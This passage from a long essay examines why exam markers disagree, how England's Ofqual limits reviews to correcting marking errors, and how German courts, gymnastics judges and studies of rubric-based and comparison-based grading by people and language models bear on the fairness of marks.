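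On the error view, the two lists are noisy measurements of the same quality, and many papers near the cut-off land on the wrong side by bad luck. On the range view, a conference receives many papers, none better than the others, and must reject some because it has too few places. Comparing two committees' verdicts doesn't show which view is true. The similar results in 2014 and 2021 show that the inconsistency persists, but not that either committee would have made the same choices again. To find out, the organisers would have had to send some papers back to the same committee and ensure it couldn't recognise them.

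### How much belongs to each source

The evidence doesn't support any single figure for the share of disagreement that is legitimate. It does allow some narrower estimates.

In the hard-to-mark experiment, the two error categories cover at most 17 of the 56 English answers, so at least 39 answers, or 70 percent, involved only uncertainty. In biology, between 23 and 44 of the 64 answers involved an error, depending on how much the categories overlap, which leaves between 31 and 64 percent with uncertainty alone. These percentages don't measure how far apart the marks were, and they come from scripts that schools had already challenged. Since uncertainty also covers stereotypes and hasty reading, the percentages are better read as upper limits on legitimate difference in this sample, assuming the researchers classified the errors correctly.

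Among the German correctors, the 30 percent of the disagreement due to general severity is the only share with a single identifiable source. Differences in severity are the easiest kind of disagreement to correct, but they needn't be errors, since a strict corrector can apply a defensible standard consistently.

### Sorting a disagreement

An exam office can investigate a particular disagreement without knowing these shares. It can start by having the two examiners of the lottery script mark it again some weeks later, mixed in with other scripts and without seeing their earlier marks. If the 3 becomes an 8 and the 11 becomes a 7, most of the original gap was noise. If they give 3 and 11 again, their views are stable, although they may have remembered the script.

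With a batch of scripts, the office can estimate how much of the disagreement is noise. In the German experiment, the variance of the marks given to a script averaged 3.6. If the same corrector's repeated marks for a script had a variance of 1.8, half of the disagreement would be noise, and the rest would come from lasting differences between correctors.

Next, the office should ask both examiners for written reasons before either sees what the other has done. Each then reads the other's reasons, but not the other's mark, which might influence her. If the first examiner finds that she overlooked the student's answer to the main objection, she will probably withdraw the 3, and the office has found an error. If she doesn't withdraw it, the reasons should show what the examiners disagree about. An oral question might settle whether the student understood the law on gratuitous promises, but if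 the examiners disagree about how much the conclusion counts, the office has to look at its standard.

It can then clarify the standard and have the script marked again, preferably by new examiners as well. If it rules that the conclusion earns no points of its own and the marks become 10 and 11, the gap came from the standard. Such rulings don't always work, though. *KI-Unterstützung und Rohpunkteschemata* (Strecker, Hähnchen and colleagues, 2025) concludes that marking with a scheme of points is more objective, but Nagl reports that law assessments were still marked inconsistently when markers shared criteria but did not moderate (compare and adjust) their marks.

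Even when a ruling works, the 3 wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the old rules may have left the point open.

A bias can survive all of this, because it is stable and examiners rarely mention it in their reasons. The office can look for one by giving some examiners a handwritten copy of an answer and others a typed copy. A consistent difference between the two sets of marks would be an error, even if each examiner sincerely defended her own mark.

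If the examiners still differ after all these steps because one gives the side issues slightly more weight, that is the best candidate for a legitimate difference. Someone who believes in a single correct mark can still insist that one weighting is wrong, but she would have to argue about the purpose of the exam, since marking the script again would only produce the same two marks.

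## How graders can be held to account without an answer key

Two examiners who weigh a script's side issues differently may never settle who is right. But if one skipped the second page, an exam office can show this without knowing what mark the script deserves. Exam boards, courts and sports federations rely on such checks, and they also compare graders with their colleagues.

### What an office can prove

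| Failure | What gives it away | Record the office needs |
|---|---|---|
| Not reading the whole work | The mark or comments conflict with a passage in the script | The script with the examiner's annotations |
| Relying on irrelevant features | Copies that differ only in that feature get different marks | Marks for paired copies, such as one typed and one handwritten |
| Treating like work differently | The same point earns credit in one script but not in another | The examiner's marks and notes for the whole batch |
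| Contradicting her own standard | The mark doesn't follow from the weights she set | Her weights, written down and dated before marking |
| Giving reasons that don't support the mark | The reasons describe an answer worth a different mark | Her written reasons and the mark scheme |
| Giving another mark on blind re-grading | Her second mark for the same script is far from her first | The first mark and a clean copy of the script |

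Howard and Black (2017), in *Evaluation of Reviews of Marking and Moderation 2016*, give an example of the first failure. A biology student called a sampling method "stratified" but then described sampling in random places, which the mark scheme didn't allow. The first examiner gave a mark for "stratified", probably because she was scanning for keywords. In a mathematics script, the marking software showed only the top of a graph. The examiner gave a mark for the shape there and missed a wrong shape further down that should have cancelled the mark.

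A single script rarely shows that an examiner relied on an irrelevant feature. Nagl reports that grades in the German state exams differ by candidates' gender and by the origin of their names. These gaps justify an investigation but don't prove bias, because the scripts may also differ in quality. Marking copies of one answer under different names would rule out differences in quality.

To prove that an examiner contradicted her own standard, the office needs a record from before she started marking. Suppose the lottery student's examiner noted that the conclusion was worth a fifth of the points, and then gave a 3 solely because of the conclusion. Her note shows that the mark didn't follow her standard. Without it, she could say afterwards that the conclusion had always counted for most of the mark.

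Blind re-grading should allow for small differences, since an examiner who gives the same script an 11 in June and a 10 in July has not really failed.

None of these failures shows that the mark is wrong, so the student is entitled to a proper marking, which may result in the same mark. An examiner can also pass all six checks while applying a bad standard.

### Hidden scripts

Exam boards in England test their examiners while they mark. As *Marking consistency metrics* explains, senior examiners select some of the year's answers and agree on a "definitive" mark for each. The marking software inserts these "seeds" into every examiner's work at unpredictable times. They typically make up about 5 percent of what she marks. She doesn't know which answers are seeds and can't see their definitive marks. If her mark for a seed matches the definitive mark or is within a set tolerance, she carries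 on. Otherwise the board may give her guidance, retrain her or stop her from marking. The student who wrote the seed gets the definitive mark.

Seeds are useful for catching examiners who become careless. An examiner who marks 400 answers will meet about 20 seeds. If she skims one answer in ten at random, she has about an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of skimming at least one seed, although the mark she guesses may still fall within the tolerance.

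Since the definitive mark can itself be wrong, the board should ask an examiner for her reasons before retraining her.

Some boards also have two examiners mark the same long answer without seeing each other's marks. In one version, the student gets the higher mark unless the two are further apart than the tolerance, so close marks are treated as equally acceptable. In another, the second examiner is always senior, and her mark counts because her judgement is treated as better even when the marks are close.

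### Correcting only errors

After results day, a school can ask the exam board to review a student's paper. Before 2016, reviewers sometimes replaced one legitimate mark with another, often a higher one. Since then, they may change a mark only to correct a marking error. Ofqual's *GCE Qualification Level Guidance* (2019) defines such an error as a mark that "could not reasonably have been awarded" given the student's answer, the mark scheme and the board's procedures.

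The reviewer goes through the paper question by question. She first looks for administrative errors, such as an answer that nobody marked. If each answer to a question has only one correct mark, she checks that the student received it. If the question calls for academic judgement, she looks for mistakes that involve no judgement, then asks whether the examiner's judgement was unreasonable. For example, the examiner may have missed a point that any competent examiner would have credited, or given marks that seem to have no rationale. The reviewer corrects any error she finds, re-marking only as much as necessary, and records her reasons.

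The reviewer may not consider whether a mark proposed by the school would be better than the original. Ofqual argues that replacing one reasonable mark with another would give students who request a review an unfair advantage over those who don't. It also bars anyone with a personal interest in the outcome from reviewing, including anyone whose pay depends on how many errors they find.

In the first summer under the rule, exam boards changed 67,900 grades, 25 percent fewer than the year before, according to Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE and GCE* (2016). They changed 18 percent of the grades that schools challenged, compared with 19 percent in 2015, so most of the drop came from schools challenging fewer grades. The drop is therefore weak evidence that reviewers had become stricter.

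### Could reviewers tell an error from an opinion?

Howard and Black studied this question for Ofqual with 175 scripts that the exam boards had reviewed in 2016. The scripts came from GCSE mathematics and English literature, which students take at about 16, and AS-level biology, usually taken a year later. Experienced reviewers worked in pairs with subject experts, who kept asking them what error justified a change to the mark. Two pairs then met and tried to agree on the mark a correct review would have produced.

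The boards' reviewers had arrived at the same mark as the four participants for only 28 percent of the scripts and at a different one for 60 percent. The participants couldn't agree on a mark for the remaining 12 percent, which were mostly in English literature.

Reviewers changed the mark on 35 scripts where there was no marking error to correct. On about twice as many, the researchers' panel also changed the original mark, but to a different total from the reviewers'. Reviewers were usually too generous, and on 12 scripts they added marks when the panel thought they should have deducted some.

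The results look much better for individual questions, where the boards' reviewers and the panel agreed 93 percent of the time. Both figures can be true because a paper contains many questions. If a reviewer has a 95 percent chance of handling each of 20 questions correctly, and her mistakes are independent, she gets the whole paper right only 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰).

Ofqual announced in *Distinguishing between marking errors and differences of opinion* (2017) that examiners had been able to tell the two apart and had followed the new rules in "a clear majority of cases". That fits the figures for questions but not those for whole scripts, and a student's grade depends on the whole script. However, the 60 percent figure overstates how often reviews go wrong, because Howard and Black deliberately picked few scripts whose marks reviewers had left unchanged.

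English literature was by far the hardest subject to review, with agreement on only half of the questions. When students mixed good passages with long irrelevant ones, some examiners ignored the irrelevant material, while others thought it showed a lack of understanding and undermined the rest. Mark schemes sometimes supported both approaches, so a reviewer couldn't prove that either one was an error.

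Howard and Black also surveyed nearly 1,300 reviewers. Three quarters strongly agreed that they leave a mark alone if the original examiner could justify it. Yet half said they would change a mark to give a student the benefit of the doubt when the examiner hadn't. Only 64 percent had received any training in conducting reviews.

The survey suggests that many reviewers accepted the rule but didn't apply it consistently, and better training could help with that. But the panel's marks were also judgements, reached through discussion among its members while Ofqual's researchers were present. Some of the 60 percent may therefore reflect reasonable disagreement about what counts as an error. Under an error-only rule, reviewers don't have to find the best mark, but they still have to agree on which marks are unreasonable and what should replace them.

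It is also unclear how a reviewer should treat small excesses that add up. If an examiner is two marks too generous on each of three essays, each mark may not count as an error on its own, but the total is six marks too high. Howard and Black saw reviewers change the mark for one answer because of the total, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that reviewers check for errors question by question.

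### The summer of 2025 and Sherwood's objection

*How many exam grades include marking errors?* (Sherwood, 2026) reports from Ofqual's statistics that reviewers found marking errors in 198,880 of the 513,045 components (exam papers or pieces of coursework) they reviewed for the summer 2025 exams, or 38.8 percent. Many of the errors were small. Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) shows that 16 percent of the GCSE marks under review changed by one mark, and fewer than 5 percent by five or more. Reviews changed 1.1 percent of all grades.

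A changed mark does not prove that the original was wrong. In Howard and Black's sample, the panel found no error in 35 of the 160 scripts whose marks the boards' reviewers had changed. Reviewers may have improved since then, but if they still replace legitimate marks, counting every change as an error gives too high a figure. Reviewers also miss errors, as the panel found in 3 of the 15 scripts whose marks the boards had left unchanged.

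The figures are also a poor guide to which subjects have the best marking. Reviewers changed 76 percent of the marks they reviewed on one GCSE economics paper, but only 17 percent on the most widely reviewed English language paper. Examiners may mark English more accurately, but it may also be harder to prove that a mark for an essay is unreasonable. If so, reviewers following an error-only rule would find the fewest errors in subjects with the vaguest marking standards.

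Sherwood (2025), in *What Ofqual's new exam data reveals about grading errors*, asks how many errors remain in the 97.1 percent of marks that nobody reviewed. He tries to answer this in a 2026 article, where he calculates that between 24 and 66 percent of the challenged grades must have contained an error, depending on how many of the faulty components belonged to the same grade. He suggests that the same range may hold for all grades, although he says his analysis might be wrong.

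The extrapolation is weak because schools can look at marked scripts before they ask for a review and may pick the ones that look badly marked. Sherwood replies that this selection can't have had much effect, because reviewers found no errors in 61 percent of the components they saw. But they could have found errors in the other 39 percent even if only 15 percent of all components contained errors, provided schools were fairly good at spotting them. To find out whether the extrapolation holds, Ofqual would have to review a random sample of unchallenged scripts, which would be well worth doing.

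Sherwood's other objection applies even when markers make no errors. In an article for SecEd, a magazine for secondary teachers, he complains that the annual statistics don't show how likely a grade is to match the one a senior examiner would have given. Under the error-only rule, a student with a reasonable mark of 64 keeps her grade even if a senior examiner would have given her 66, which would have earned the next grade up. Ofqual's consistency figures imply that many students of essay subjects are in this position.

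Before the rule existed, Glenys Stacey, then the head of Ofqual, explained the regulator's view in *Making a mark…* (2014), writing that some questions have no absolute right mark. When a student moved up a grade on appeal, the two marks differed on average by only one or two, within the tolerance that boards allow their examiners. The change made the first mark seem wrong, but she considered it "no more 'wrong' than the second mark".

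If Stacey is right, the student with 64 can't call her grade a mistake. She can still complain that it depended on which examiner marked her script, and Stacey's argument doesn't address that complaint. The fairness argument doesn't address it either, because it is an objection to giving second opinions only to students whose schools ask for them. A board could instead mark every script near a grade boundary twice, which would cost more but wouldn't favour anyone who pays for a review. Ofqual could also publish how reliable grades are each year, as Sherwood demands, without changing the error-only rule.

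### German courts and second thoughts

An English reviewer has to accept the mark scheme. If the scheme gives no marks for finding a contract in the lottery case, the student can't use a review to argue for them. Under Germany's rule on answer latitude, a court would decide for itself whether her solution was defensible.

Courts leave the rest of the evaluation to the examiner, as long as she stays within the limits Nagl lists. She must have read the script completely and correctly, applied her own standards equally, avoided improper considerations and not contradicted herself. These limits largely correspond to the failures in the table above, and a court can check whether she kept to them without deciding what mark the student should get.

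If a candidate raises substantiated objections, the examiners must also reconsider their evaluation themselves. An objection such as "You wrote that I ignored the main counterargument, but I answer it on page two" gives them something to check, while "I deserve more than a 3" does not. The candidate needs the examiners' reasons to write such an objection, though she has no right to a note explaining every point.

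It makes sense to ask the original examiner to reconsider a mark, because she knows her own standard and remembers how she treated similar scripts. But she may want to defend her mark, and reviewers tend to keep a mark they are shown, which is probably also true when the mark is their own. Reconsideration is therefore likely to work better when the complaint is that she overlooked a page than when it is that she undervalued an argument.

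### Judging the judges

Sports federations often hold judges to account by comparing them with other judges. Mercier and Heiniger (2018), in *Judging the Judges*, developed a system for international gymnastics that gives judges feedback, helps assign the best ones to the most important competitions, and checks for bias and cheating. They used data from competitions in the 2013–2016 Olympic cycle.

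The published version, *Judging the judges*, describes how the system rates a judge. It takes the difference between her mark and the gymnast's true level of performance, then divides it by the size of the error judges usually make in such a case, which depends partly on the apparatus. An error of 0.3 points is ordinary in an event where judges are usually off by 0.3, but three times the usual size in one where they are usually off by 0.1.

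Since nobody knows the true level of performance, the system has to use a substitute, such as a panel's verdict or that of experts who watch the video afterwards. At the 2023 World Championships, seven judges scored the execution of each routine. According to *Judging the judges*, an article on the Olympics website, the organisers dropped the two highest and two lowest scores and averaged the other three. Scores of 8.1, 8.2, 8.4, 8.5, 8.5, 8.7 and 9.3 give a result of about 8.47. Mercier explains in the article that judges may miss different deductions, but together they come very close to the true quality of the performance.

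This is plausible for gymnastics, where judges look for faults in a routine that lasts a minute or so and may miss one. It is less plausible for essays, where examiners can disagree without having missed anything. Rating examiners by their closeness to the panel would also have put the strict Thai examiner last, whether or not she was right.

Judges who know they will be compared with a panel also have a reason to guess its scores. A judge who thinks a routine deserves 8.9 but expects her colleagues to give it 8.5 can improve her own rating by giving it 8.6. The panel's scores then look more consistent but contain less information, because its members no longer judge independently.

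Judges also conform when they are unsure. In one experiment, 23 certified Flemish gymnastics judges sat in panels of up to five and scored 30 vaults on video. Panels that received feedback on colleagues' scores during the first 15 vaults scored more alike than panels that didn't, and the effect continued after the feedback stopped. This suggests the judges treated those scores as evidence of the right one. That can be reasonable for any one judge, but it lets an early mistake spread through the panel.

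Pressure towards the middle may also reduce bias. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026) analysed 29,383 scores from competitions in which some expert judges scored their own compatriots. Judges gave compatriots significantly higher scores on panels that counted every score, but generally not on panels that dropped the extreme ones. Perhaps they saw little point in exaggerating a score that the panel would then drop. But the competitions may have differed in other ways, and a rule that drops extreme scores also drops the score of an honest judge who noticed something the others missed.

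An exam office can get some of the benefit at a lower cost by having examiners submit their marks before they see anyone else's. If an examiner's marks are far from the panel's, the office can then read her comments rather than assume she was wrong.

### Process and outcome

Graders can be held accountable for their results, as when a judge is rated on how far her scores are from the panel's, or for their process, as when an examiner has to explain how she reached a mark. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on both kinds of accountability in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that people often judge better when they are accountable for their process.

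In one of these experiments, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw had students choose which of two products should get extra marketing money, told them their choice had done badly, and let them divide another sum between the two. Students who expected to be evaluated on how they made their decisions were less inclined to keep funding their first choice. In another, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates found that participants who had to justify their procedure gave better calibrated probabilities, which more closely matched how often they were right. Participants who had to answer for their accuracy gave noisier probabilities.

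Accountability doesn't always make people more careful, though. Lerner and Tetlock conclude that people think more self-critically when they know in advance that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they can't guess. If they can guess those views, they tend to move towards them. If they find out that they must explain themselves only after they have made a decision, they tend to defend it.

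Later evidence is less favourable to process accountability. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Welton Chang and colleagues assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Those held accountable for the accuracy of their forecasts did better than those held accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But examiners, unlike forecasters, have no outcome to check their judgments against, so an examiner held accountable for her results is in effect held accountable for agreeing with other examiners.

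That makes the case for process accountability stronger in grading than in forecasting, provided that examiners can't satisfy it with polished paperwork. An office could tell examiners before they start that it will pick some scripts at random, including ones that nobody challenges, and ask for the reasons behind the marks. The person who asks should know the subject and keep her own view of the script to herself. She can ask where the student answers the main objection and what the mark would have been without that answer.

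## What a rubric settles and what it leaves open

An examiner can answer such questions more easily if she decided before marking what would earn points and recorded that decision in a rubric. For the lottery case, the rubric might give 3 points for explaining how a contract differs from a favour, 5 for using the facts that show what the two people intended, 4 for answering the strongest objection and 6 for the rest of the problem. The exam office has no answer key to check these numbers against, so it needs some other reason for holding students to them.

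### Why a rubric helps without an answer key

If the exam office sets the marking criteria before anyone opens a script, an examiner can't adjust them to suit a particular student. She will also mark the last script of the week by the same criteria as the first.

A rubric also has an author whom students can ask to change it. Hufeld's correctors had no scheme of points, so a student would have had to guess how much each of them thought an answer to the objection was worth. If the office is named as the author of a rubric that gives the answer 4 points, she can argue that it should get 6, and the office can change the figure for everyone.

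A score on one criterion, such as a 0 out of 4 for the objection, is also easier to contest than a whole mark. Nagl prefers rubrics largely for this reason. He calls grading auditable if people can check the standard, its application to each script and the final decision. He would keep rubrics as the default for exams, though he accepts that other methods do better on some measures.

The reasons for having a rubric support a bad one about as well as a good one. An office could publish a signed rubric in advance that gives handwriting 10 of the 18 points, and every student could then check her handwriting score.

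The three positions also imply different views of what a rubric is. On the single-verdict view, it is an estimate of what the exam's standard already requires, so a criterion can be mistaken even if everyone applies it perfectly. On the range view, the exam office may just be choosing one of several defensible weightings so that equally good scripts get equal marks. On the third view, much of the search for the best mark happens while someone writes the rubric, but an examiner who then only ticks boxes hasn't finished that search.

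### Wrong criteria and missing ones

An office could test its rubric against a second rubric for judging rubrics, but then it would have to justify the second one. Researchers can instead look for known faults. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists nine, including missing criteria, rigid criteria and weights that don't match each criterion's importance.

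A panel of five judged which criteria were essential in 60 rubrics that human experts had written for professional and programming tasks. The panel's judgments could be compared with the rubric's weights in 48 cases. In 10 of these, the less essential criteria tended to carry more points, so an answer could fail on something important and still score well.

However, the panel consisted of five expert profiles that GPT-5.5, a language model, generated for each task. So the finding is that human experts sometimes disagree with a model about what matters. That is a good reason to reread those ten rubrics, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

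A rubric also can't settle a case that its author didn't think of, such as the missing citation in the Thai bar exam. Nagl describes a more worrying example from Poland, where a model graded three model-written judgments from an exam for the public-procurement appeals board. The model had the exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, yet it gave the judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors.

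Perhaps the committee should have listed in advance the errors that are each enough to fail an answer. Nobody tested whether this would have changed the model's scores, and examiners disagree about which errors belong on such a list. Writing the list would at least have revealed that disagreement before anyone failed because of it.

Another option is to let the examiner depart from the rubric. German courts treat a scheme of points as a non-binding aid. But if she can add points freely for her overall impression, much of the variation the rubric removed will return. As a compromise, Nagl suggests letting her award up to, say, a tenth of the points for something the rubric doesn't cover, such as an unusual but sound solution, provided she writes down why. On the German scale that is less than two points, which would help a candidate near the pass mark but wouldn't make up for the points lost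 by one whose whole approach is missing from the rubric.

### Making room for more than one answer

Graders can most easily accept several answers by giving points for arguments instead of conclusions, which also fits the German rule on answer latitude.

This works as long as the conclusion doesn't affect what the student has to do next, but it often does. Suppose the office changes the lottery problem so that the model solution finds a contract. In step A, worth 4 points, students decide whether the two people made a contract. In step B, worth 6, they decide whether the one who forgot the ticket owes damages for breaking it. A student who defensibly concludes that there was only a favour has no contract to discuss in step B, so she can earn only 4 points even if she does everything her answer requires.

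| Student | Points earned | Out of 10 | Rescaled to the steps that arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a contract, does step A perfectly and half of step B | 4 + 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Finds a favour, does step A perfectly, doesn't reach step B | 4 | 4 | 10 |

If the office keeps the total at 10, the second student gets 40 percent for a faultless answer, so in effect she still loses marks for her conclusion. If it rescales her total to 4, she gets full marks for less work and scores higher than a classmate who did step A perfectly and made one small slip in step B. Nagl, who gives this example, thinks no formula resolves the problem and the examiner has to set a rule.

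She can tell every student to answer step B on the assumption that there was a contract, as German exams sometimes do, so that everyone can earn all 10 points. Or she can write a separate path for students who find a favour, with other steps worth 6 points, such as whether someone who breaks a promise of this kind is liable without a contract. The points should reflect how difficult those steps are, since a short argument can be harder than a long one. If the second path demands less, she has to decide how many points a perfect short answer is worth, perhaps 7 or 8. She should choose her rule before she sees who took which path.

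The original lottery problem poses the opposite difficulty. Our student concludes that there was a contract and therefore has to discuss damages, but the model solution treats the arrangement as only a favour, so a rubric drawn from it has no points for that discussion.

Separate paths are only for defensible answers. If a student denies the contract on plainly bad grounds, she loses points in step A, and the examiner has to judge the rest of her answer in light of that decision. If she wrongly holds the contract void and concludes that nobody owes damages for breaking it, her conclusion follows from the earlier decision, so taking off points for it would count one mistake twice. If she instead awards damages for breaking a contract she has called void, she has made a new mistake, which the examiner should count.

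The grader therefore has to record why a step is missing. "Not met", "not applicable" and "could not tell" all appear as zero in a column of points, but only the first is a fault in the answer. Some answers also contradict themselves, for example by finding a contract on one page and a favour on the next. A model grader that can follow either path might pick the one that scores higher, which would reward the student for not committing to a conclusion.

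If an answer fits none of the rubric's paths, the grader should send it to a person. The number of such answers depends on how well the rubric's author anticipated what students would write. Nobody yet knows how well model graders would recognise such answers. Nagl found no study that had tested an automatic grader of legal answers on alternative paths or on mistakes that follow from earlier ones.

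### Agreement with and without a rubric

Most of the evidence for rubrics concerns how closely graders agree. Nagl reports that in the German mock exam Strecker and colleagues studied, marks spread over 5.25 points in a group of graders without a points scheme and over 2.94 points in a group with one.

Rubrics seem to help models too. In one study in Nagl's survey, open models graded German criminal-law scripts from a few examples, without a rubric or sample solution, and their marks were almost unrelated to those of research assistants. When Al Zubaer and colleagues later gave GPT-5 a sample solution and a grading scheme, its agreement with human graders (weighted kappa) rose from .31 to .60 in criminal law and from .58 to .91 in public law. The grading scheme helped more than the sample solution. But the public-law figure appears to rest on only 16 scripts, and GPT-5.1 agreed less with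 the human graders when given the same materials.

Cope and colleagues had GPT-5 grade 205 student scripts from four American law-school finals. The correlation between its grades and the professor's was between .66 and .80 without the professor's rubric and between .78 and .93 with it. Asking for a separate score on each element of the rubric brought no further improvement.

This is fairly good evidence that a task-specific rubric helps a model grade as the professor does. We should expect this, because the rubric describes what the professor was looking for. If she undervalues a good argument, a model using her rubric will probably undervalue it too, and its grades will still correlate highly with hers.

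In a narrower test, *HealthBench* (2025), a benchmark by Arora, Wei and colleagues for models' answers to health questions, compared physicians with a model grader, GPT-4.1, in judging whether answers met particular criteria. On 34 "consensus" criteria, Nagl reports, the model agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. So a model can apply a clear medical criterion roughly as a physician would. The comparison doesn't test whether those 34 criteria cover what matters in an answer, and physicians may agree more easily on consensus criteria than on others.

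Similar comparisons can overstate a model grader's reliability. In a benchmark of legal research, model graders agreed with the majority vote of three attorneys at a kappa of .71 to .73, while the attorneys agreed with each other at .64. A majority vote is steadier than any one attorney's judgment, so these figures don't show that a model is more reliable than an attorney.

### How much the official answer does

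Even small models can apply some rubrics well. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each answer 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams at three levels of reasoning effort and then grade all the answers. Differences between answers explained 95.6 percent of the variance in scores, while differences between graders explained 0.2 percent. The more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave much the same scores.

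In this study, however, "rubric" includes the official answer wherever the exam board published one. Lin removed the criteria and levels from twelve of the questions but left the official answers. The graders' intraclass correlation hardly changed, going from .880 to .888. When Lin removed the official answers as well, the correlation fell to .628 and scores rose by about 7 percent of full marks. Greater reasoning effort also began to make a difference, because the graders now had to work out the answers themselves.

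The title therefore overstates what the experiment shows. An official answer to a geography question is close to an answer key, and small models may well be good at comparing a student's answer with one. The essays in the sample had no official answer. Whether the graders had a rubric of up to 26 levels or no guidance, their scores for the six sets of essays were within 4 percent of full marks of each other. The essays may have been equally good, or the graders may have been unable to tell good prose from better. Nobody knows which, because no human examiner marked the essays.

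Lin's result also seems to conflict with the German one, where the grading scheme helped more than the sample solution. A likely explanation is that an official answer to a short question establishes what is correct, while a sample solution to a legal problem shows one way to solve it but not how much each step is worth. Another difference is that Lin measured agreement among models, while Al Zubaer and colleagues measured agreement with people.

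### Longer rubrics are not always better

An office that wants more consistent marks might make its rubric more detailed. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, tested five ways of having a model apply a rubric. The simplest put the whole rubric in one prompt. In the other four, a model rewrote the rubric in more detail, software split it into weighted subcriteria, the model graded one item at a time, or software tuned the prompt. The report compared the results with experts' scores on four sets of work, including school essays and answers to biology questions.

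The single prompt was best overall, and by a wide margin in a test of whether models had complied with harmful requests. GPT-4.1's scores in that test differed from the experts' by an average of 10 percent of the scale with the original rubric, 24 percent with subcriteria and 44 percent with the rewritten version. The three methods were almost level on the essays, at 13 to 14 percent. Grading one item at a time seemed to help smaller models with long lists of biology criteria, although the differences may be due to chance.

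The report's main figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, mostly reflects the difference between models rather than the benefit of having a rubric, because the weaker baseline models had the rubric too. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, and they may cope better with detailed rubrics. Still, Dev and colleagues give an office a good reason to try a short rubric before it pays for a long one.

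### When attorneys compare instead of score

Rubrics do much worse in *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study by researchers at Stanford University, the data company Snorkel AI and the legal AI company Harvey. They chose 30 tasks from legal practice, such as drafting an email telling a client what it may do before a merger closes. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels of quality by telling it to be excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including depth, precision and judgment. For each task, a practising attorney either used an expert's rubric to score three answers, one from each level, or compared the three in pairs and picked the better of each pair.

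The researchers turned the attorneys' choices into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each level a strength, θ. The chance that level q beats level r is

e^θq / (e^θq + e^θr)

If two levels have equal strength, each wins half the time. If their strengths differ by 1, the stronger one wins about 73 percent of the time. For the rubric, the researchers ranked the levels by their average scores.

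They then measured how well each ranking matched the intended order, using a rank correlation. With three levels, the correct order gives 1, swapping two neighbours gives .5, and reversing the order gives −1. Across the 30 tasks, the correlation averaged .908 for the comparisons and .150 for the rubric scores. Ranking 24 tasks perfectly and swapping two neighbours in the other six would give .9. Random rankings would average 0, so the rubric scores recovered the order only a little better than chance. Scoring with the rubric also took longer, with a median of 4.74 minutes against 1.92 for a comparison.

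Differences in strictness between attorneys can't explain the gap, because each attorney who used the rubric on a task scored all three levels. A strict attorney therefore lowered all three averages. The scores were also widely spread, so attorneys using the rubric weren't giving everything a high score.

People may just find it easier to tell which of two answers is better than to score one by itself. Or attorneys may recognise qualities, such as persuasiveness, that the rubric writers couldn't put into criteria. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The second is more troubling for rubrics, because better training wouldn't help attorneys give credit for something the rubric leaves out.

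GPT-5.4 also recovered the intended order better by comparing than by scoring. But its rankings had an average correlation of only .375 with the attorneys' when both made comparisons, and .200 when both used the rubric. An evaluator who switches to comparisons still can't assume that the model's rankings will match attorneys'.

### Was the intended order the right one?

The intended order comes from the prompts, and nobody independently established that the "excellent" answers contained better law. A prompt that asks for excellence may also produce a more assured style, which may influence attorneys who compare two answers. When GPT-5.4 compared "excellent" and "good" answers to the same task, it preferred the excellent one only 69 times out of 100. The researchers had an attorney with over 30 years of experience check that the differences were realistic, but they concede that style may have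 revealed each answer's intended level.

The prompts also changed all six qualities together. Real work is more mixed. A memo can be thorough but imprecise, for example, and separate criteria may be more useful for judging it because an overall preference hides the trade-off. A rubric might also give points for finding particular clauses in a contract, which Claude may have found or missed regardless of how the prompt described quality. The scores could then correctly reflect which clauses Claude found and still not match the intended order.

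But noise probably explains part of the poor result. When several attorneys scored the same answer with the rubric, their agreement was only moderate, at .442. Nagl notes that nobody had checked these rubrics against graded answers, so better ones might have narrowed the gap. On the American law finals, where students' answers cover different issues, GPT-5 did no better when it used the professor's rubric to compare scripts than when it used the rubric to score them.

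These limits make the size of the gap uncertain, but they don't account for it. An office that uses rubric totals to measure overall quality should worry about this result.

### What a ranking can't supply

If the lottery student learns only that her script came 40th out of 200, she doesn't know whether she passed or what her answer lacked. The same script might come 90th in a stronger year. An office could solve part of this by adding a few anchor scripts, whose marks it has already settled, to the ranking and passing everyone who ranks above the anchor marked 4. But it would then have to justify that 4, and it would still have to give each student reasons. Nagl found no test of a method that compares scripts with anchors and gives a reason for each criterion.

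A ranking also can't show that two essays are on a par in Chang's sense. If half the jurors prefer the deep essay and half the broad one, the Bradley-Terry model gives both the same strength, as though they were equally good.

*JudgmentBench* recommends comparisons as the default for legal benchmarks, and rubrics when evaluators need to know what went wrong. This makes sense if the aim is to find out which model writes better memos. For an exam, rubrics are a better default, since the student needs a mark she can understand and challenge.

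An exam office can still use comparisons to test its rubric. It could show examiners pairs of scripts without their scores and ask which is better and why. If they repeatedly prefer the lower-scoring script because it deals more fairly with the other side's argument, the rubric probably lacks a criterion for this.

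## Grading the argument when the conclusion is contested

The lottery student's examiners could give her points for her argument whether she concludes that there was a contract or only a favour. Some questions are so contested that nobody could write a credible model solution. Philosophers still disagree about whether people have free will, so an examiner who graded essays on it by their conclusions would mostly reward students for agreeing with her. She could instead grade only the reasoning.

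In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) grade arguments about what they call conceptual questions. Nobody can check the answers to these questions, and there is no accepted method for finding them, but people can make progress by arguing. Cooper and colleagues think arguments are easier to grade than conclusions, especially when the grader can see what each argument responds to.

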